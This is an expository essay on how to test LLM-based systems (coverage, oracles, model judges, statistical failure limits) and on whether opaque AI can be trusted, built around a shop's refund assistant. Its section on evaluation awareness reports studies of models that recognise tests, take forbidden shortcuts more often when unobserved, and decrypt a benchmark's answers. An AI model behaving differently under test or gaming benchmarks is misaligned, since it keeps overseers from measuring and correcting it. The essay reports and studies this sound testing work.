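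Wiesbrock and Großmann leave generative systems for later work. One difficulty with including them is deciding how narrowly to group the inputs. For the refund assistant, "customers within 30 days" is probably too broad a group, since a message with two dates is harder than one that gives the number of days. The tester can split the group by how the customer gives the date, then by language, then by length, but without a readable procedure it is hard to know when the groups are narrow enough. Estimating the probability for even one group also takes many runs.

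### Coverage without branches

Testers of ordinary code can measure how much of it their tests have run. The refund rule has two branches, and the tests at 30 and 31 run both, so branch coverage is 100%. Full coverage doesn't prove a program is correct, and Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even running every path is usually not enough. A low figure is still useful because it points to code that no test has run.

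Code coverage is nearly useless for testing an LLM, because a single question runs almost all of the code that computes answers.

Researchers have tried to measure test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level. Later versions are based on how strongly neurons respond or on combinations of features.

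The analogy with code is weak because a neuron usually serves many purposes, unlike most lines of code. In the toy layer that represents cats, taxes and Tuesdays with two neurons, a text about cats activates the first neuron and a text about taxes activates the second. These two tests therefore reach 100% neuron coverage without any text about Tuesdays.

Experiments have also produced evidence against the measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and predictions skewed towards particular classes. A tester who aimed for a high score could therefore end up with worse tests.

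For LLMs, Ma and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by meaning. Testers could turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and check that the tests reach every cluster. They could also list types of task, style and difficulty and test the combinations, or use entropy to measure how varied the outputs are.

These measures can expose an obvious gap, such as a set of tests with no angry customers, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the tests are sufficient. The messages about 30 and 31 days would have almost the same embedding, though they need opposite answers. Similarly, if the assistant approves half the requests and refuses the other half, the entropy of its yes-or-no decisions is at its maximum, even if every decision is wrong.

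No measure of test adequacy, or how much testing is enough, has become standard. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) examined five popular open-source tools in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* and found that none addressed test adequacy. Dobslaw and colleagues later looked at six tools, including Promptfoo and DeepEval, and found no coverage or adequacy criteria in any.

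They sketch such a criterion for a program that sorts software users' reports into four types, such as bugs and feature requests. The team collects at least 50 reports of each type and makes three harmless variants of each report, for example by changing the spacing. For a fifth of the reports, it also writes two versions that come close to belonging to another type. The shop could do the same with refundable and non-refundable purchases. This gives a team a clear stopping point, but the figure of 50 is a choice, and nobody has shown that an assistant that passes at that point will handle other messages equally well.

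### Deciding whether an answer is right

So far the tester has been able to tell a pass from a failure. Doing so is often the harder part of testing, and testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker described programs whose correct output is impossible to determine, or too difficult to determine in practice. Hamlet and Taylor considered the lack of an oracle typical, and the main obstacle to running the very large numbers of tests that confidence requires.

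The refund program has an easy oracle because the shop's policy gives the right answer and the program outputs either yes or no. The policy is just as clear for the assistant, but the assistant answers in free text. When a refund is due, a simple check that searches for the word "approved" would accept "Your refund has not been approved" and reject "Of course, just bring it back". Bernot and colleagues call an oracle valid if everything it accepts is correct, and unbiased if it accepts everything that is correct, so the word search is neither valid nor unbiased.

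The shop can avoid some of this by making the assistant output a separate label, either "approve" or "refuse", which ordinary code can compare with the policy. But the customer reads the message, which may promise a refund even when the label is "refuse". An answer may also have to meet several requirements at once. Hudson and colleagues note that a customer-service answer counts as incorrect if it is rude but accurate, or polite but wrong.

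People often test these systems just by reading the output. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built LLM-based applications in 21 teams. The most common method was manual exploratory testing, followed by unplanned manual testing. The students reported unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to prompts, and uncertainty about whether outputs were correct. They were undergraduates on one course, so professional teams may do better, but reading every answer is impractical for any team once there are thousands of messages.

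### Relations, repetition and model judges

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. If the assistant approves a refund after 20 days, it should also approve one after 19 days, all else being equal. Translating the message into Spanish shouldn't change the decision. A tester can generate thousands of such pairs automatically, and when a pair breaks the relation, at least one of its two outputs is wrong.

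An assistant that approved every refund would satisfy both relations, so the tester also needs some tests with known answers. The passes at 30 and 31 days show that the assistant is right for every other number of days if more days can never turn a refusal into an approval. But the tester has checked that relation only for certain pairs and wordings, so relying on it elsewhere means making the uniformity assumption again, this time about the relation.

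Another substitute is to repeat a question and look for differences between the answers, as Bach did with the apple pie recipe. This reveals mistakes that vary between runs but misses those that recur every time, so it becomes less useful as models become more consistent.

The most flexible substitute is a second model that judges the answers, which all six tools that Dobslaw and colleagues examined offer. Judges do well when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. The 3% figure from the audit of *Humanity's First Exam* is encouraging, but it covers only answers that the judge may have wrongly marked incorrect, not wrong answers that it passed.

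More open-ended judgements are less dependable. Dobslaw and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess the six tools from their documentation, using a detailed checklist. Overall, its assessment largely agreed with theirs, but it often mistook a passing mention of a feature for real support. It credited a tool with combining the results of repeated runs if the documentation mentioned such runs, even when the tool did no statistical analysis. A judge of refund answers could similarly pass a message because it mentions the 30-day limit, even if it applies the limit wrongly.

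A judge's mistakes also matter more as the system it judges improves. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of wrong answers but fails 3% of correct ones. It will flag 18 wrong answers and about 29 correct ones. The apparent failure rate is then 4.7%, more than double the real 2%, and most of the reported faults are false alarms. A pass from this judge is still useful, because only 2 of the roughly 953 passed answers are wrong.

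This last figure assumes that the judge catches 90% of the mistakes this assistant makes. If both models miscount the days from 30 January to 1 March in the same way, the judge will pass every answer with that error. The shop can look for shared errors by having a person check a sample of the answers the judge passed, as well as the ones it failed.

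## What thousands of test runs can establish

The shop can estimate how often the assistant goes wrong without inferring its answer to one message from its answer to another. A tester can draw messages at random from those that customers send, count the failures, and calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. Because the sample is random, the tester doesn't need to know how the assistant works or which messages resemble each other.

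### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant fails on a proportion *p* of messages. It has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting a random message right, so the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Even a faulty assistant can pass by luck, so the tester looks for the highest failure rate that luck could plausibly have hidden. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

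*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A program can send three million messages, but a person who spent one minute checking each answer would need about 25 working years.

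The limit means that an assistant with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.47%. If a model judges the answers and catches only 90% of the wrong ones, the limit is 0.33% when no failures are found.

### The same problem in aircraft software

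Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs, in software that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

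Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from the improvement each repair brings. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Programs that handle few inputs need much less testing to reach the same target, because they have fewer chances to fail during a mission. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program with one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing, while one with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. Many LLM-based products handle inputs at a low rate. But the calculation leaves out the time it takes to check whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli say is often much longer than running the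 program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The formula is almost the same for messages, so a shop that knows only that its assistant passed 1,000 tests should expect about a 50% chance of at least one failure among the next 1,000 customers.

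Any confidence beyond this has to come from something other than the test runs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours can expect a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed in that figure before the test began. Engineers can sometimes justify such a belief because the design is simple, or because it makes only small changes to a product that already has a good record. Algorithmic obscurity rules out the first argument for an LLM, and repair fragility weakens the second.

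IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Most uses of LLMs don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But the rule of three also rests on assumptions that a tester of an LLM can easily break, and then even a modest limit on the failure rate is wrong.

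### Three hundred questions, ten times each

Suppose the shop collects 300 customer messages, sends each one ten times, and gets 3,000 passes. If the assistant always treats a given message the same way, the repeats add nothing, so the rule of three applies to the 300 messages and gives a limit of 1%. Counting all 3,000 runs would wrongly lower the limit to 0.1%.

A standard correction covers the cases in between. With *k* questions asked *m* times each, the number of independent tests is roughly

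*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same question. If the runs are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and all 3,000 count. If they always agree, *ρ* is 1 and only 300 count. At *ρ* = 0.5 the shop has about 545 independent tests and a limit of 0.55%.

For the best models, *ρ* may be close to 1, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. Rewording messages can have the same problem as repeating them. If the shop asks a model to write ten versions of each of the 300 messages, it gets 3,000 different texts, but a customer problem missing from the original messages is probably still missing.

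Failures can also cluster in time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019, whose makers had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. In a calculation that ignored this, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling by about 2% a month. Once the researchers allowed for the clustering, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

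The same mistake can make a backup look more reliable than it is. If two models each mishandle 1% of messages and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 message in 10,000. But some messages are harder than others, so both models may fail on the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because the same inputs were difficult for them. Pan and colleagues cite recent work in which agents running on the same model also tended to fail together.

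### Messages that resemble real use

A product's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of simple messages and 4% of messages that contain two dates. If 2% of the test messages contain two dates, the tester should find a failure rate of about 0.18%. If 20% of real messages do, customers will experience a rate of 0.88%, nearly five times as high. Running more tests with the same mix would make the tester's estimate more precise, but it would not bring it closer to the rate customers experience.

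The obvious remedy is to take the messages from real use, and OpenAI does this on a large scale by replaying old ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator, a habit known from GPT-5.1. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

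Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as tools that didn't respond as they would have in real use. The old conversations contributed less. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the product's environment would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Testers therefore need a realistic product environment as well as realistic messages. The study left out business customers, developers using the API and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them.

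### After an update

Suppose the assistant passes 899 tests, fails the next one, and then passes 100 more after the shop repairs it. Only the last 100 tests used the repaired assistant, so the shop can't add the earlier 899 passes to them. Those 100 passes alone give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault and could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program again for a long time without a failure.

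Pan and colleagues treat the evidence for a system's reliability as no longer valid once its model, document collection or tools change, including when a vendor replaces the model. Engineers of conventional systems can often keep part of the old evidence because they can show that a new component is better and that the others are untouched, but nobody can yet show this for a retrained LLM.

Most updates leave most answers unchanged, so throwing away all the old results would still be too strict. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much to trust a development method that has succeeded in all *n* attempts so far. Someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five updates in a row have done the shop no harm, the formula gives the sixth an 86% chance of being harmless. The next update will probably be fine, but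 that doesn't justify skipping the tests. The shop could also keep the old evidence valid for longer by staying on one model version, where the vendor allows it.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in real use. LLMs can often distinguish the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their own company's older ones.

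These scores show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, if the models answer honestly, an assumption nobody has tested. The question may also put the idea of a test into the model's output. How test-like a record looked depended partly on which model wrote it. This should have had no effect, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings of the real records.

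How often models spontaneously recognise that they are being tested depends heavily on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Li and colleagues cite a study in which the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs that involved scheming. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives 1–2% for the same model and 20.6% for later experimental models. Hobbhahn's employer, Apollo Research, tests models for deceptive behaviour. It found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The rate for Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly that of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

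A model may mention being tested less often but still recognise just as many tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers to an honesty test gave even a weak sign that the model had recognised the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

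Anthropic's recent system cards therefore cover internal activity as well as text. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it reported that recognising a test seemed to have affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and complains that the system card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The figures also depend on an AI investigator and an AI judge interpreting the internal activity correctly.

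The evidence on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their evaluation awareness, and less when researchers increased it, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the statement and 53% with it. In the post, peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison used only one artificial task.

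OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false account of the test's purpose made them substantially worse. This may help reconcile the two studies, since the sentence added for Fable 5.2 hinted at the benchmark's purpose by stating that it measured behaviour.

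Recognising a test can distort measurements of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Such a result counts as a success in the score but is weak evidence of how well the model finds information.

Since the effect can raise or lower the failure rate, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. It probably matters most for staged temptations and emergencies, and much less for a routine question about a kettle. Tests built from real conversations also help. Williams and colleagues found that models treated replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, and much less often than traditional safety tests.

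### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A vendor may test a few thousand requests and then handle a billion, so some failures will first appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model would show a particular unwanted behaviour in response to that query. A pass-or-fail test can miss the difference between a query that would fail once in a thousand attempts and one that would fail once in a billion, because both may pass.

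Testers can ask one question many times to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior they are testing for, but they have to try new questions to find a riskier one.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise with the number of queries in a regular way. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and write *Q*(*n*) for the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the scores approximately follow

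log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 3 to 2. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

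To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For Claude models from 2024, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large, though mostly where both the forecast and the true value were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

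The risk across all queries can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If a vendor receives 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000

or about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total as well, with an average error of a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because a single calculation gives it exactly. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword more than half the time. Their predictions were also good for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average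 error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

The method can fail for several reasons. Ten queries determine the whole line, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the pattern continues well beyond the evidence. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The method also can't forecast a failure mode that nobody has named.

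Newer methods aim to measure a rare failure more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain bad answer 10% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce it, the estimate for the original is 1 in 100,000. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely makes a kind of mistake that the original does make. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the correction can then become so large that the estimate collapses, even though the altered model produces many failures.

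Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than an altered one, and spend more of the effort on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They choose these answers using the model's internal activity, so an outside tester of a closed product couldn't use the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual events as the starting points for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its highest risks are more accurate.

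### Comparing versions and limiting common failures

Repeated testing is much better at showing which of two versions is more reliable. Suppose the shop sends the same 3,000 random messages to its old assistant and a new one, and failures fall from 60 to 30 because the new version corrects 50 answers and breaks 20. If the versions were equally good, the 70 changed answers would split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

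Some weaknesses of the test matter less when comparing two versions because they affect both. A judge that is too lenient, for example, will usually be lenient to both. The comparison can still mislead if the new version is better at recognising tests, or if the judge is biased towards its style.

Williams and colleagues' replays were likewise good at predicting the direction of large changes between ChatGPT versions. For GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replays predicted the new rate better than an assumption of no change for 8 of them. They did so for only 3 of the 9 kinds whose rates changed less.

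Testing also works well for putting an upper limit on the rate of common failures in a fixed use. After 300 clean runs on independent, realistic messages, the shop can be fairly confident that its assistant mishandles no more than 1% of such messages. If it gets 20,000 refund requests a year and each mistake costs $30, a 1% failure rate would cost it $6,000 a year, which it can compare with what the assistant saves. It can then have someone check 100 randomly chosen real conversations each week, so it no longer has to guess what real use looks like or whether the model behaves differently when tested. After 30 weeks without a failure or an update, the 3,000 checked conversations would lower the limit to 0.1%.

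## When a system that is not understood can be trusted

The shop may never learn how its assistant decides on refunds. It can still have good reason to use the assistant, depending on the shop's evidence and what it means by trust.

Felt trust is a person's confidence in a system, while reliance means acting on its output, such as by sending an assistant's answer to a customer without checking it. A clerk with 200 messages to clear may doubt the assistant and still forward its answers unread. Warranted trust is reliance backed by evidence about how the system will behave for the task at hand.

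Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish warranted reliance from reliance that a product merely induces. Two people may accept the same correct answer, one after looking at the evidence and the other because the interface looks authoritative. A study that counted correct decisions would score them equally, but only the first person could have noticed a wrong answer.

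Some philosophers would not call any of this trust. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the trust scientists place in each other is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions. On this view, people can only rely on AI, and they rely on it blindly because it is opaque. Responsibility matters in practice, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund needs a person or a company to hold to account. But "blindly" is too strong if somebody has measured how often the system fails.

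### Whether a good record is enough

The best-developed case for relying on opaque systems is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek set out in 2018 for computer simulations. It builds on the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output, even without knowing how the algorithm works inside, if the system that produced it is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time.

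People judge a system's reliability from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as error rates, validation against real data and a history of successful use. Others concern the science, including whether experts chose sensible concepts for the system to work with. Others are social, such as replication and debate among researchers. Durán compares this to the way scientists trust a microscope because of the optics behind its design, the skill of its user and a community able to judge what the user reports.

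Durán therefore treats a record of accuracy as only part of the case for trusting a system. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network's classifications even so, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't show.

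Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that past accuracy alone justifies it. Developers usually measure accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, and models that do equally well on such a test can behave differently in real use. In some fields, unusual events are also so varied that even a large test set misses many of them. Scientists can work out where an ordinary simulation will fail because they know its equations and when they apply, but they can't do this with an opaque model.

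This objection is strong against relying on a benchmark score, but weaker against the shop's 3,000 checked conversations, which came from real customers. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, state that performance on a test is a good guide to performance in use if the test is large enough and its cases come from the same distribution as those in use. Opacity then makes no difference to the estimate. But the shop has to notice when these conditions stop holding. In January, many customers will be returning presents that somebody else bought, and a record from the summer is weak evidence of how the system will handle their messages.

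It can also be unclear which range of tasks a good record covers, which philosophers call the generality problem. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives the example of a system that answers medical questions from stored records. Describing it as reliable on "medical questions" invites people to ask questions that need a live measurement or an observation of a particular patient, and its success with stored records is little guide to how well it will answer those. Likewise, the shop's assistant has a record only on refunds, not on customer service in general.

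A high success rate can also hide a few disastrous failures. Humphreys called these statistically insignificant but serious errors, and Durán has proposed further conditions meant to prevent them. Testers can at least set a separate, stricter limit for serious failures. Alvarado (2024) also argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that an artefact's reliability may depend on internal features that any account of that reliability must include. This matters when a vendor retrains a model, because the product may look the same from outside even though those features have changed.

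### What an update does to the record

Zhao (2026) proposes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that any claim about reliability should state which users it covers, what counts as a failure, which version it applies to and which changes would invalidate it. In Zhao's example, a company accepts one version of a billing assistant only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private data. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 120 conversations with no serious failures would meet this standard.

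The claim needs rechecking if the product changes, if different people start using it, or if the company changes how it judges the answers.

Frequent updates therefore restrict how much trust a record can support. The shop checks 100 conversations a week. If the vendor replaces the model every four weeks, the shop can check only 400 conversations from each version, and the upper limit on that version's failure rate never falls below about 0.75%. To lower that limit, the shop would have to check more conversations each week.

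Input fragility weakens this argument less than one might expect. A random sample of real messages already includes customers' typos and odd wordings, so the measured failure rate includes the failures they cause. Repair fragility is a bigger problem, because the shop can't assume its results apply to the next version. A good record can therefore justify relying on a fixed version in a stable use, even if nobody understands the model.

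### Drugs and human experts

People already rely on things they can't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because it stabilises mood, although it is still uncertain why it works. *Medical black boxes and AI explainability*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, adds the example of a radiologist who can't fully explain how they recognise malignant tumours, but whose judgement other doctors can still trust.

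These examples show that trust doesn't always need an explanation. But drugs and doctors come with institutions that supply other grounds for it, and most LLMs have only parts of these:

| Ground for trust | Drugs | Doctors | General-purpose LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Clinical trials that a regulator reviews | Exams and supervised practice | Mostly the developer's own tests |
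| Stability | Fixed chemical composition | Skills that usually change slowly | Behaviour that can change with any update |
| Reports of harm | Systems for reporting side effects | Complaints and malpractice claims | Incident reports, which some laws require from the largest developers |
| Removal | Recalls | Loss of licence | Mostly the vendor's decision |

The most important difference between drugs and AI systems is stability. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) accepts that researchers can establish a treatment's effectiveness without fully knowing its mechanism, but argues that the comparison is flawed because AI systems change through updates, retraining and shifts in their data. A lithium tablet bought next year, by contrast, will contain the same active ingredient as the ones in the trials.

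Of all AI products, those sold as medical devices in the US are regulated most like drugs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises these devices before sale, collects reports of problems and can recall them. A manufacturer can also submit a plan for future changes, which addresses the problem of updates. However, monitoring after sale is weaker than review before it and relies heavily on manufacturers' reports.

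Another weakness, according to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025), is that regulators can't track the use of LLM-based tools for unapproved purposes or patients. The paper also reports that the FDA approved close to two-thirds of AI-based software devices through a route that compares a new device with one already on the market. Some of those older devices didn't use machine learning. A general chatbot that answers a medical question normally hasn't been through even this process.

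Duede argues that trust in experts doesn't carry over to AI either. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The physicist's reasons are second-hand but good, because somebody has examined the proof. A model's developers can vouch for its test scores, but even if the model has reasons for an answer, nobody can yet examine them as mathematicians examine a proof.

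Radiologists are a difficult case for this argument, since part of their reasoning is hidden too. Hospitals rely on their training, licence and a record that later biopsies can confirm or contradict. An LLM could earn similar trust in work where the right answer soon becomes known, as long as its version stays the same. It is easier to test in one respect, because a tester can ask the same question in hundreds of separate sessions without one answer influencing the next. But a vendor can replace a model without changing its name, whereas a hospital would know if a different radiologist had taken over.

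### Detecting errors and contesting decisions

The assistant's good record is little help to a customer whose refund it has wrongly refused. Huang and Grote distinguish justifying the use of a model, which depends on its performance across everyone it affects, from contesting one decision, which requires information about that decision. They note that the burden of proof also shifts from developers and the organisations using a model, who have to show that it is reliable, to the person affected, who has to find the error in their own case.

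One common aid is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how changing part of the input would change the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Producing one doesn't require access to the model's internals. But Huang and Grote find these explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. If the bank had recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the explanation could correctly describe the model's behavior without revealing the mistake.

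They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. The applicant could then enter the right salary and see whether the result changed. With an LLM, such tests would need to be repeated in several wordings, since rewording alone might change the answer.

The refused customer mainly needs to know which purchase date the assistant used and which rule it applied, and to reach someone who can reverse the decision. The shop can provide all of this without examining the model's weights. There is therefore a strong case for transparency about individual decisions, but much of that transparency is ordinary record-keeping.

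Transparency about the model itself could help with a different problem, detecting when a system gets right answers for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that models often pass tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, so no benchmark can guarantee how they will behave after release. Interpretability tools can sometimes expose such a pattern. But an account of how a system computed its answer doesn't show that the answer is true, and Durán considers it circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. An investigator who knew which facial features Wu and Zhang's network used would still have no reason to believe its verdicts.

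### Whether users can tell when to rely on an answer

A system can deserve trust for some questions and not others, so its users need a way to tell which. Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that people treat fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Explanations and displays of confidence can also change how much people rely on a system, but this helps only if they get better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

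Zhao describes Zhou and colleagues' study of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often and more consistent across prompts. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Participants overlooked some of these errors, particularly on difficult questions, where they most needed to notice them. The models are old, but a better model can still make errors that are harder for users to spot.

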